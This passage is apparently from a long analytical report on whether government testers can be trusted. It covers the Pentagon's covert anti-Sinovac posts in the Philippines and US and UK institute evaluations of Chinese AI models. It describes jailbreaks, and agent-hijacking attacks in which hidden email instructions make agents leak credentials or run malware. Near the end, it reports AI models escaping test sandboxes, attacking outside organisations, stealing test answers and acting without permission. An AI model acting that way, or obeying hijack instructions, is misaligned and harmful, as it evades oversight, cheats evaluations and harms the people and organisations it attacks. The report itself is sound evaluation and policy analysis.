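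The Philippines' slow early vaccination is weaker evidence of harm from the disparagement than it first appears. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, told Reuters she was sure many people had died unnecessarily. But the country had started vaccinating only that March. By the following January the government reported that more than 54 million people had completed two doses, even though Sinovac's had been the main vaccine for most of that time.

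Filipinos also had other reasons to be wary. In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries most confident in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Two years later the French company Sanofi disclosed that its new dengue vaccine, which schoolchildren had already received, could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. Vaccination rates then fell sharply, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. Many Filipinos also distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. According to a commentary in Fulcrum, the Pentagon's campaign "likely exacerbated" the difficulties. That is plausible, but the dengue scare and the sea dispute could have produced much the same reluctance without it.

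Reports from the targeted countries are inconclusive. In *COVID-19 vaccination implementation in six lower- and middle-income countries*, participants from the Philippines and Kyrgyzstan recalled that mistrust of certain brands made it harder to use limited supplies. Central Command had aimed its posts at both Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, yet Uzbekistan distributed tens of millions of Chinese doses.

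Researchers would struggle to repeat Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's Pakistani study in the Philippines, because nobody outside the operation knows who saw the posts, and X has removed the accounts. They could instead check whether parents became less willing to vaccinate their children after the operation was disclosed in June 2024. In 2026, false posts about a sick child circulated during a campaign that vaccinated more than seven million Filipinos, according to Arab News' *Viral anti-vaccine posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (2026), but the article does not link the posts to the Pentagon.

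### Experiments on a vaccine's country of origin

Survey experiments can measure how much a country's name alone puts people off a vaccine. *The shot, the message, and the messenger* (Argote, Barham and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru in January 2021, before mass vaccination began there. The 6,489 participants, all of whom were reluctant to take a Covid vaccine or wanted to wait, each saw five imaginary vaccination campaigns. The producer, the person recommending the vaccine and other details varied randomly, and some versions gave the vaccine's real efficacy from trials. This design, called a conjoint experiment, makes it possible to estimate the effect of each detail separately.

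When the description named no producer, 52% of respondents were willing to take the vaccine. The table shows how the answers changed, in percentage points.

| Vaccine | Effect of naming the producer | Efficacy shown | Further effect of showing the efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovac (China) | −11 | 50% | A further fall |
| Sputnik V (Russia) | −5 | 91% | +7.6 |
| AstraZeneca-Oxford (UK) | +2.1, not significant | 70% | A slight fall, not significant |
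| Pfizer (US) | +2.5 | 95% | +5.9 |

People were more willing to take a vaccine if they trusted the government of the country that made it. Respondents offered Sinovac's vaccine doubted its safety and distrusted their own government's motives for using it. The study did not test where this distrust came from. Reuters did not report an American operation against Sinovac in Latin America, so the Pentagon probably had little to do with the 11-point drop in willingness when Sinovac was named. Fazze had attacked AstraZeneca's vaccine in the region weeks before, yet naming AstraZeneca did not lower willingness, which fits Facebook's view that the campaign failed.

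*Which vaccine attributes foster vaccine uptake?* (Stöckli, Spälti and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment, in which 5,432 people in France, Germany and Sweden rated and chose between pairs of hypothetical vaccines. Respondents liked Chinese and Russian vaccines less, but effectiveness and side effects influenced them more than origin did.

Other surveys suggest that the penalty depends on the audience. *Examination of Preferences for COVID-19 Vaccines in Hungary Based on Their Properties* cites an Israeli survey in which the public preferred an American or British vaccine with 60% efficacy to a Chinese or Russian one with more than 90%. Physicians would accept the more effective vaccine if it had been evaluated by the US drug regulator's standards. In Hungary, by contrast, a March 2021 survey found that vaccine-hesitant people trusted Chinese and Russian vaccines more than Western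 ones. *Country of origin effects in explaining motivations for COVID-19 vaccine acceptance* (Olsen and Tuu, 2024), a non-randomised survey of 593 people in Vietnam, found that the image of the producing country was associated with higher acceptance of American and Russian vaccines but lower acceptance of Chinese ones. Vietnam has a long friendship with Russia and a maritime dispute with China.

### A true claim from a rival government

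Part of the Pentagon's message to Filipinos was true, since Sinovac's vaccine prevented fewer infections than the American ones. In a large Brazilian trial it was 51% effective against symptomatic Covid-19, according to WHO guidance quoted by Common Dreams, compared with 95% for Pfizer's in a separate trial. The Brazilian trial also found Sinovac's vaccine 100% effective against severe disease and hospital admission. The comparison with Pfizer was of little use to Filipinos in 2021, who usually had to choose between Sinovac and waiting because American vaccines did not become widely available in the Philippines until early 2022.

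The campaign did not rely on this evidence. In July 2020, when the fake accounts were calling the vaccine a fake, Sinovac was still testing it. Doubting the vaccine at that stage was reasonable, but the posts gave its Chinese origin as the reason for doubt.

Washington might not have been believed even if it had openly made only the true claim. The United States was competing with China for influence over Duterte's government, so Filipinos would have had good reason to discount an American warning. Fake accounts avoided this problem, because someone who took the writer for a fellow Filipino with nothing to gain would have given the warning far more weight than it deserved.

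Exposure of the campaign then discredited the accurate warnings along with the false ones. The Pentagon has not published its posts and disowns the ones Reuters found, so Filipinos cannot check which of its claims about Sinovac were sound. They may also doubt people who criticised the vaccine honestly under their own names. China's foreign ministry could respond that it had long accused the United States of manipulating social media, and in this case it was right. Anyone who remembers the episode has some reason to doubt later American warnings about Chinese products, including assessments of Chinese AI models.

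By 2021, instead of disparaging Sinovac's vaccine, doctors could have told people its real efficacy, which came from a trial in Brazil, without any help from Washington. In the Latin American experiment, showing respondents Sinovac's real efficacy made them less willing to take it, and showing them Sputnik V's offset the entire drop in willingness caused by its being Russian. A recommendation from the national medical association raised willingness by about 4 points more than one from the president, and by 6 to 7 points more than one from a religious leader or a newspaper.

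Russian outlets similarly mixed true and false claims. AstraZeneca's vaccine did use a modified chimpanzee virus, and there were real reports in March 2021 of a possible link to rare blood clots, which Russian state media covered intensively. Europeans could ask the European Medicines Agency how serious the risk was, but the same outlets were telling them that the agency was politically biased. Readers who believed this lost the most obvious way to check which of the Russian claims were true.

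## The US government's tests of Chinese AI models

In September 2025 the US government's AI testing institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them weaker, more expensive to use and far easier to misuse than American ones. It has since tested several more Chinese models, and some did better. The institute's official tasks now include defending American technology against foreign regulation, which gives readers in other countries a reason to doubt its negative findings about Chinese models. Anyone with enough hardware can check many of its capability scores, because the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, but most of its safety findings rest on tests that it keeps private.

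### From safety to dominance

The institute began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" by sharing details of their models with the institute. The institute also wrote testing guidelines and ran a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart.

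In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Donald Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

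Some of the tasks of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) would suit a safety institute in any country. It drafts voluntary security guidelines and tests models for risks from hacking and biological or chemical weapons. But it must also assess "adversary SI systems", track the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. Abroad, it has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". It works on evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

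Most of this predates the institute's latest name. The 2025 announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation already listed assessing adversary systems and malign foreign influence as part of its job.

None of these tasks requires anyone to falsify a result, but they do mean that the government, as the institute's employer, gains when a Chinese model fails. The government is open about this. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race and adds, "We intend to win it." Buchanan and Keohane test an institution's integrity by whether it has betrayed its declared goals. That test is not much help here, because an institute whose goals include American dominance doesn't betray them by serving American interests, and a foreign reader objects to the goals themselves.

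### The DeepSeek evaluation

The institute published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, after Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, including public ones and ones the institute had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

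Two of the tests measured how easily an attacker could misuse a model. One used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. The other used agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Hijacked agents in the institute's simulated environment sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

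| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Likelihood that a hijacked agent follows the attacker | 12 times as high (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1 | Best model solved over 20% more |
| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average |
| Inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |

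R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the others presumably did worse on the first two rows. The jailbreak result is the strongest, because it gives both rates and the gap is very large. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because it gives only a ratio. If American agents obeyed the attacker 1% of the time, DeepSeek's would obey 12% of the time, but if the American rate was 8%, DeepSeek's would be 96%.

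The political result looks a little smaller when the rates are given. On one set of questions, chosen because they were politically sensitive, V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Lutnick's statement appeared above the findings in the same announcement. He called the evaluation "groundbreaking" and described its subject as "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself was more careful, with disclaimers that the results were preliminary and that including a model did not mean endorsing it, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American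 AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted.

DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" in hacking skills, but not in everything. On Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40%, according to figures CAISI published that December. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% against 90.2% for the best American model, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on two mathematics tests and a science test. The results gave no support for a conclusion about "foreign AI" in general, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, DeepSeek. French or Korean developers could reasonably have felt that the conclusion covered their models too, though nobody had examined them.

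### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The institute next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones. When asked about the party's talking points, the model went along with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. By the institute's own figures, a developer building an Arabic service on Kimi had little censorship to worry about.

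In April 2026 the institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. To compare models on a single scale, it treats them as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance *p* that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

*p = σ(θ − δ)*

The function σ turns the gap into a probability, with a gap of zero giving 50%. The institute estimates all abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, then converts abilities into points. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a score of 999, and V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means roughly 13 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

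The institute concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. V4 Pro came within a point of Opus 4.6 or beat it on the five science and mathematics tests, so the disagreement comes mainly from three other tests, on which it scored 14 to 17 points lower. These are a hacking test, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and PortBench, the institute's own test of rewriting software in another programming language. The puzzles and PortBench are not public. The institute said that it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it looked for tests DeepSeek would fail. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

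GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, got the most favourable report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The assessment has no political test, but it includes a page on Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which fits CAISI's job of tracking competition better than its job of testing safety.

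As the invented example at the start showed, a tester's findings against its own interest deserve more weight than those in its favour. Some praise for Chinese models still suits American interests. An official who wants money or urgency for a race can use the finding that they are highly capable. But nobody in Washington benefits from reporting that a Chinese model is cheaper than an American one or hard to hijack, and a body set on condemning Chinese products would hardly have published those findings. They are the best evidence that the institute's staff report what they find.

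### Results an outsider can check

A sceptic in Jakarta can repeat one of these tests on the published weights only if the benchmark is public. The GLM-5.2 assessment labels most of its benchmarks as public or private.

| Subject | Benchmark | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | GPQA-Diamond, FrontierScience and three sets of competition problems | Yes |
| Fixing software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes, though scores shift with the setup |
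| Hacking | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive | Yes |
| Rewriting software | PortBench | No, the institute keeps it private |
| Abstract reasoning (V4 Pro only) | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | No, a foundation outside government holds it |
| Agent hijacking | HijackEval | Only in part: some attacks are public, the test is not |
| Malicious cyber and biology requests | The institute's own question sets | No |

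Most of the capability scores can be checked, unlike most of the safety scores. The institute reproduced the developers' published scores on public tests to make sure that it was running the models properly. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, which was generous treatment of an "adversary", since GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

Private tests also have advantages. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well by remembering the answers. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as falling between two newer Anthropic models on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench, which no developer had seen, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Publishing a list of dangerous biology questions would also be unwise. But when tests are private, a reader who distrusts the institute has nothing to examine.

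A sceptic could write new malicious requests and try them on GLM-5.2. That would not reproduce the institute's percentages, but it would show whether the model is easy to misuse. The American results are harder to check. For the capability tests, the American companies' models ran with their outer safeguards off, in versions the public cannot get. For the safety tests, those safeguards were on, while GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for someone who downloads it. The institute explains both choices, and they are defensible. However, the safety tests compare American services with a bare Chinese model, and the institute warned that Z.ai's hosted version might behave differently.

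### No political test for American models

The institute also tested American models on the questions about China. It gave GPT-5 the same test as Kimi K2 Thinking, and its DeepSeek evaluation reported American scores too. But in these evaluations it did not test whether American models repeat misleading claims that suit Washington. Such a test could ask who was behind the secret campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines and check whether a model names the US military.

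Other researchers have given models from several countries the same political test. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how DeepSeek-V3 performed on a benchmark of foreign policy decisions that already covered American, European and Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek tended to recommend escalation, as other Chinese models did. The benchmark measures how models would handle a crisis, not whether they repeat propaganda, but every model got the same questions about every country.

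The Chinese problem is probably bigger, as the institute could reply, because Chinese rules control what a model may say about politics. That makes a lopsided result likely, but it doesn't justify skipping the test, especially now that the White House has issued its own orders on political bias in AI.

Researchers outside the US government have also found that Chinese models are censored and repeat the party line, so a reader who trusts nothing from Washington can reach much the same conclusion as the institute. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an experiment by the European think tank CEIAS, found that Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the question concerned another country. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency for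 Sweden's government, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cited a non-profit's data showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released. The institute had called the same model the most censored Chinese one it had tested. The institute looks partisan because it did not test for American bias, but that does not make its finding about Chinese models wrong.

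### Hartford's attack and the report's defenders

Eric Hartford, who develops uncensored AI models, called the DeepSeek evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying. He accused the institute of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the downloaded weights, which sends data to nobody. He invited readers to run the model at home and check their network traffic.

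He is right about backdoors, and the distinction between the app and the weights is good. But his home experiment doesn't address the hijacking result. An agent can read a stranger's email and follow the instructions in it, even when the model runs on a private machine. If the agent has access to the user's passwords, it could send them out even if China had no involvement.

Some of his other complaints are weaker. He objected that the institute had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. The absence of Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models is a fair criticism. He also said the institute gave no method for its cost comparison, but the testers had counted the cost of whole runs, including retries and failed steps. His strongest objection was to the "secret benchmarks", and the later reports answered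 it only in part. Hartford also has an interest, since his work depends on open models staying respectable.

The defenders mostly talked about what the findings could be used for. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese telecoms company. A ban on government devices is a reasonable response to a model that complies with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, but it is also what a foreign reader would expect a trade rival to do with the report.

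### The quarrel over distillation

By September 2026 the United States was also accusing Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the new model gains abilities its makers did not have to develop themselves. American announcements described this distillation as "industrial-scale."

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the charge was groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said that AI companies everywhere distil, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington was smearing a common practice to protect its monopoly. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also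 said the two countries' leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI.

In Xinhua's account, the ministry defended distillation as normal but did not deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models. Its charge of double standards doesn't quite hold, because publishing a model's weights invites others to build on it, and selling access to a closed model usually does not. Still, the ministry had a point about the US government's interest. The government that grades Chinese models was also threatening to punish their makers, and a third country could easily see the grades as part of a campaign against those companies.

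### Who decides what gets published

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the testing institute. According to other reports, the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

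Ted Budd, a Republican senator, protested in a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the institute for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", and asked the officials to let it publish "to the extent possible". His argument for openness was itself based on competition with China. He did not mention readers abroad, whom secrecy would harm most because they could not check a classified result.

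The institute has continued to publish evaluations. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), and NIST lists a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute, followed by a report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai had said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Because that warning came from the model's Chinese developer, it is hard to dismiss as American propaganda, though it also serves as advertising.

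In November the Associated Press nevertheless reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing. Both accounts could be true if the order, whatever its wording, mainly stopped reports on American models. The three models named in the institute's reports since June are all Chinese. These reports still include American scores for comparison, but American officials choose when to make the comparisons. If the institute publishes full reports only on rivals' models, readers could be misled even if each report is accurate, because they never see an American model examined for its own faults.

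Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information on 12 October that officials planned to move three of the institute's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Also in October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Indonesia had closed a laboratory because the US Navy ran it, although its medical work was sound, and a government could object on similar grounds to the institute's closer ties to the White House and the director of national intelligence.

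Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also lost two directors since April, one of them fired within days of being hired, and the head of NIST was filling in.

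The institute also published a draft guide to measuring uplift on 24 November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI model improves what a person can do. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

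## The Kimi K3 test and the international network of AI institutes

On 23 July 2026 the American and British AI institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Supporters of American restrictions on Chinese AI hope that a British partner will make such tests harder to dismiss as protectionism. How much this helps depends on whether Britain would refuse to endorse a conclusion it thought wrong. Both institutes also belong to a ten-member international network that agrees on testing methods but does not certify anyone's results.

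### What the institutes measured

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, so the institutes reported before the public could download the model. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of K3's hosting arrangements (CAISI, 2026).

One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task gives the model a known flaw in web browser software and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The other was "The Last Ones", a company network that the British institute simulates on its own computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

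| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Progress through the simulated network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds one time in four would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 24% of the time, so K3 may be more reliable than it looked. The gap in average steps is large enough that this uncertainty hardly affects the ranking.

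The institutes called the results preliminary and listed their limits. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The American institute placed K3 on its overall hacking scale using ExploitBench alone, but used many more tasks to place other models, so K3's margin of error is wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British institute AISI published earlier that month, tested two other Chinese models and acknowledged that AISI's setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its staff had not tuned the tests to them. The same could be true of K3.

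### American models without their safeguards

As in the American institute's earlier capability tests, the American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, though these are on in the public versions. K3 attempted the attacks anyway, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. Someone with bad intentions and an ordinary subscription might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The institutes did not report how the public American versions respond to the same tasks, so their results do not show whether this is true.

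The test therefore gives grounds for both reassurance and concern. K3 is a weaker hacker than its American rivals, but once its weights are public, nobody can add controls to the copies or take them back. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) told readers in Hong Kong that the findings challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. Three weeks later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter asking the commerce secretary what he planned to do about it.

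Since Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, outsiders with enough hardware have been able to repeat the ExploitBench test on it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Outsiders can't check the American results because, as Shen noted, the institutes did not name the American models, and the public can't get the versions without safeguards. The British institute had named every American model in its own study that month, so it is hard to see what withholding the names protected here.

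### How much a British signature adds

A joint test produces a single verdict. The partner institute's signature helps a reader who suspects the American institute of bias only if the partner would refuse to sign a false verdict.

In the invented example at the start, the interested tester gave 27 true "unsafe" verdicts and 49 false ones out of 100 products, so an "unsafe" verdict raised the reader's estimate that a product is unsafe only from 30% to 36%. If a partner signed all the true verdicts but blocked half of the false ones, 24.5 false verdicts would remain, and a joint "unsafe" verdict would raise the estimate to 27 out of 51.5, or 52%.

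| False "unsafe" verdicts the partner would block | Reader's estimate that the product is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 52% |
| Nine in ten | 85% |

Nobody outside the two governments knows where Britain belongs in this table. Its incentives differ from America's. British start-ups use cheap Chinese models, and Britain gains less than the United States if those models fail. But the British institute depends on American companies for voluntary access to their unreleased models, and it has worked closely with the American institute since the two agreed in April 2024 to test models together. The two institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model later that year.

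Separate tests of the same models are better evidence than the joint test, because the British institute could have contradicted the Americans in public. The Americans had put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight. In its own study, the British institute put GLM-5.2's hacking ability four to seven months behind. It found that V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short hacking tasks but did worse than one seven months older in the simulated network. The two institutes' estimates are close, though they measured slightly different things.

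Institutes that agree could still be making the same mistake. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on what the two institutes should tell other countries, Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, argued that institutes that avoid all duplication risk a research "monoculture" in which nobody catches an error in the common method. On that view, a joint test saves money but gives up some of the checking that two separate tests would provide.

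### Testing as a step towards restrictions

The clearest case for joint tests comes from a former US State Department official who wants to restrict Chinese models and had previously written a report on Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His article *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security in August 2026, proposed turning the K3 exercise into standing joint assessments among close partners. He wrote that shared evidence would make any restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism".

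He called testing a "necessary prelude" to standards, which would start out voluntary and later enter government contracts. The Commerce Department could then bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. He also wanted the United States to "go on offense" against China's AI developers through tighter export controls and sanctions.

He made a good argument that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, and he criticised his own government for withholding evidence. He recalled that the American institute had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languish[ed]" for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. An allied government asked to ban a model would reasonably want to see test results first.

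But Chinese officials can also read the essay, whose author had already concluded that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards he wanted the tests to inform. Some of the evidence, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, is less one-sided than his conclusion. One of his proposed measures was "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". By definition, an American model could not fail that measure by repeating Washington's line.

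He also offered two precedents for a ban, and test results would matter for only one of them. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well the product worked. A similar ban on Moonshot would not depend on K3's scores. The other precedent, a 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles, covers a whole category of technology. Under a rule like that, test results could help decide which models to include. A single former official does not set policy, but a Chinese diplomat who wanted to portray the K3 test as preparation for a ban could quote him.

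*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), also published by Just Security, takes the opposite side. It proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass the same tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before sale in the United States. Restricting only Chinese models would use safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism". China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens all models before public release there, though for political content. The essay suggests that a neutral international agency might be the best tester, and that Washington could invite China to help build it. That would address the complaint about American motives more fully than a British partner can, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it would give such an agency access to its companies' unreleased models.

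### What Britain could offer instead

Chatham House, a London think tank, published *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) the day after the joint test. The commentary argues that Washington and Beijing were both preoccupied with who may have which models, when the urgent question was what the models do. It recommends that Britain use its institute's technical credibility to work on that question, and that it not follow the United States if Washington tightens restrictions on Chinese AI, since a ban would fall hardest on British firms that can't afford models from the largest American labs.

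Events that summer supported the argument about behaviour. In July OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reported that its models had also escaped and attacked three organisations. According to Khanna's letter, K3 escaped from a test environment in August. Companies in two rival countries had built models with the same fault, so banning either country's products would not have removed it.

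A model's origin matters more for other faults. Chinese law shapes what Chinese models say about politics, and testers who ignored origin might never think to look for that. Chatham House's advice is sound for cheating and escapes, but less convincing if it means testers should ignore nationality in every test.

The American essayist wants Britain to use its institute's reputation to help build the evidence for restrictions. Chatham House argues that Britain's judgement is valuable because it does not depend on who built the model, and that this would be harder to believe if the British government routinely followed American bans.

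### The British institute's record

The essayist wrote that K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from the British institute, and that the institute's published work had covered only American systems until 2026. He saw this as part of AI policy experts' habit of giving China "a free pass". The claim needs some qualification, because the institute tested open-weight models internally through most of 2025 but kept the results private, and its July 2026 study covered GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro before the K3 assessment appeared.

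The imbalance exists because the most capable hacking models were American and American companies were willing to share them. The imbalance still makes K3 an awkward start, since the institute's first report devoted to a Chinese model carried the name of an American agency whose job includes assessing adversaries.

The institute, which calls itself AISI, has published findings that American companies would not welcome. A July 2026 study on its blog found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and one from September found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked suppliers' software without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine tests, which suggests that it cares about more than its image. However, none of these findings embarrassed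 the American government, so they are weak evidence of how the institute would behave in a disagreement with Washington.

The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 affects how it is seen abroad. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By not focusing on speech, it avoids the disputes over political content that surround the American tests of Chinese models. But governments also use the word "security" for defence and intelligence, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Its technology chief has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These links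 are ordinary for a government body, but a sceptic abroad would still notice them.

### Beijing's answers

Neither the Chinese government nor Moonshot seems to have replied publicly to the joint test. The day before it came out, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's technology to build K3. On the day of the test's release, a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded to that accusation by saying that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools, as Phoenix TV's *美方指控中国人工智能企业抄袭，外交部回应* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry's first direct reply about Moonshot was also about copying, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Moonshot has denied the accusation.

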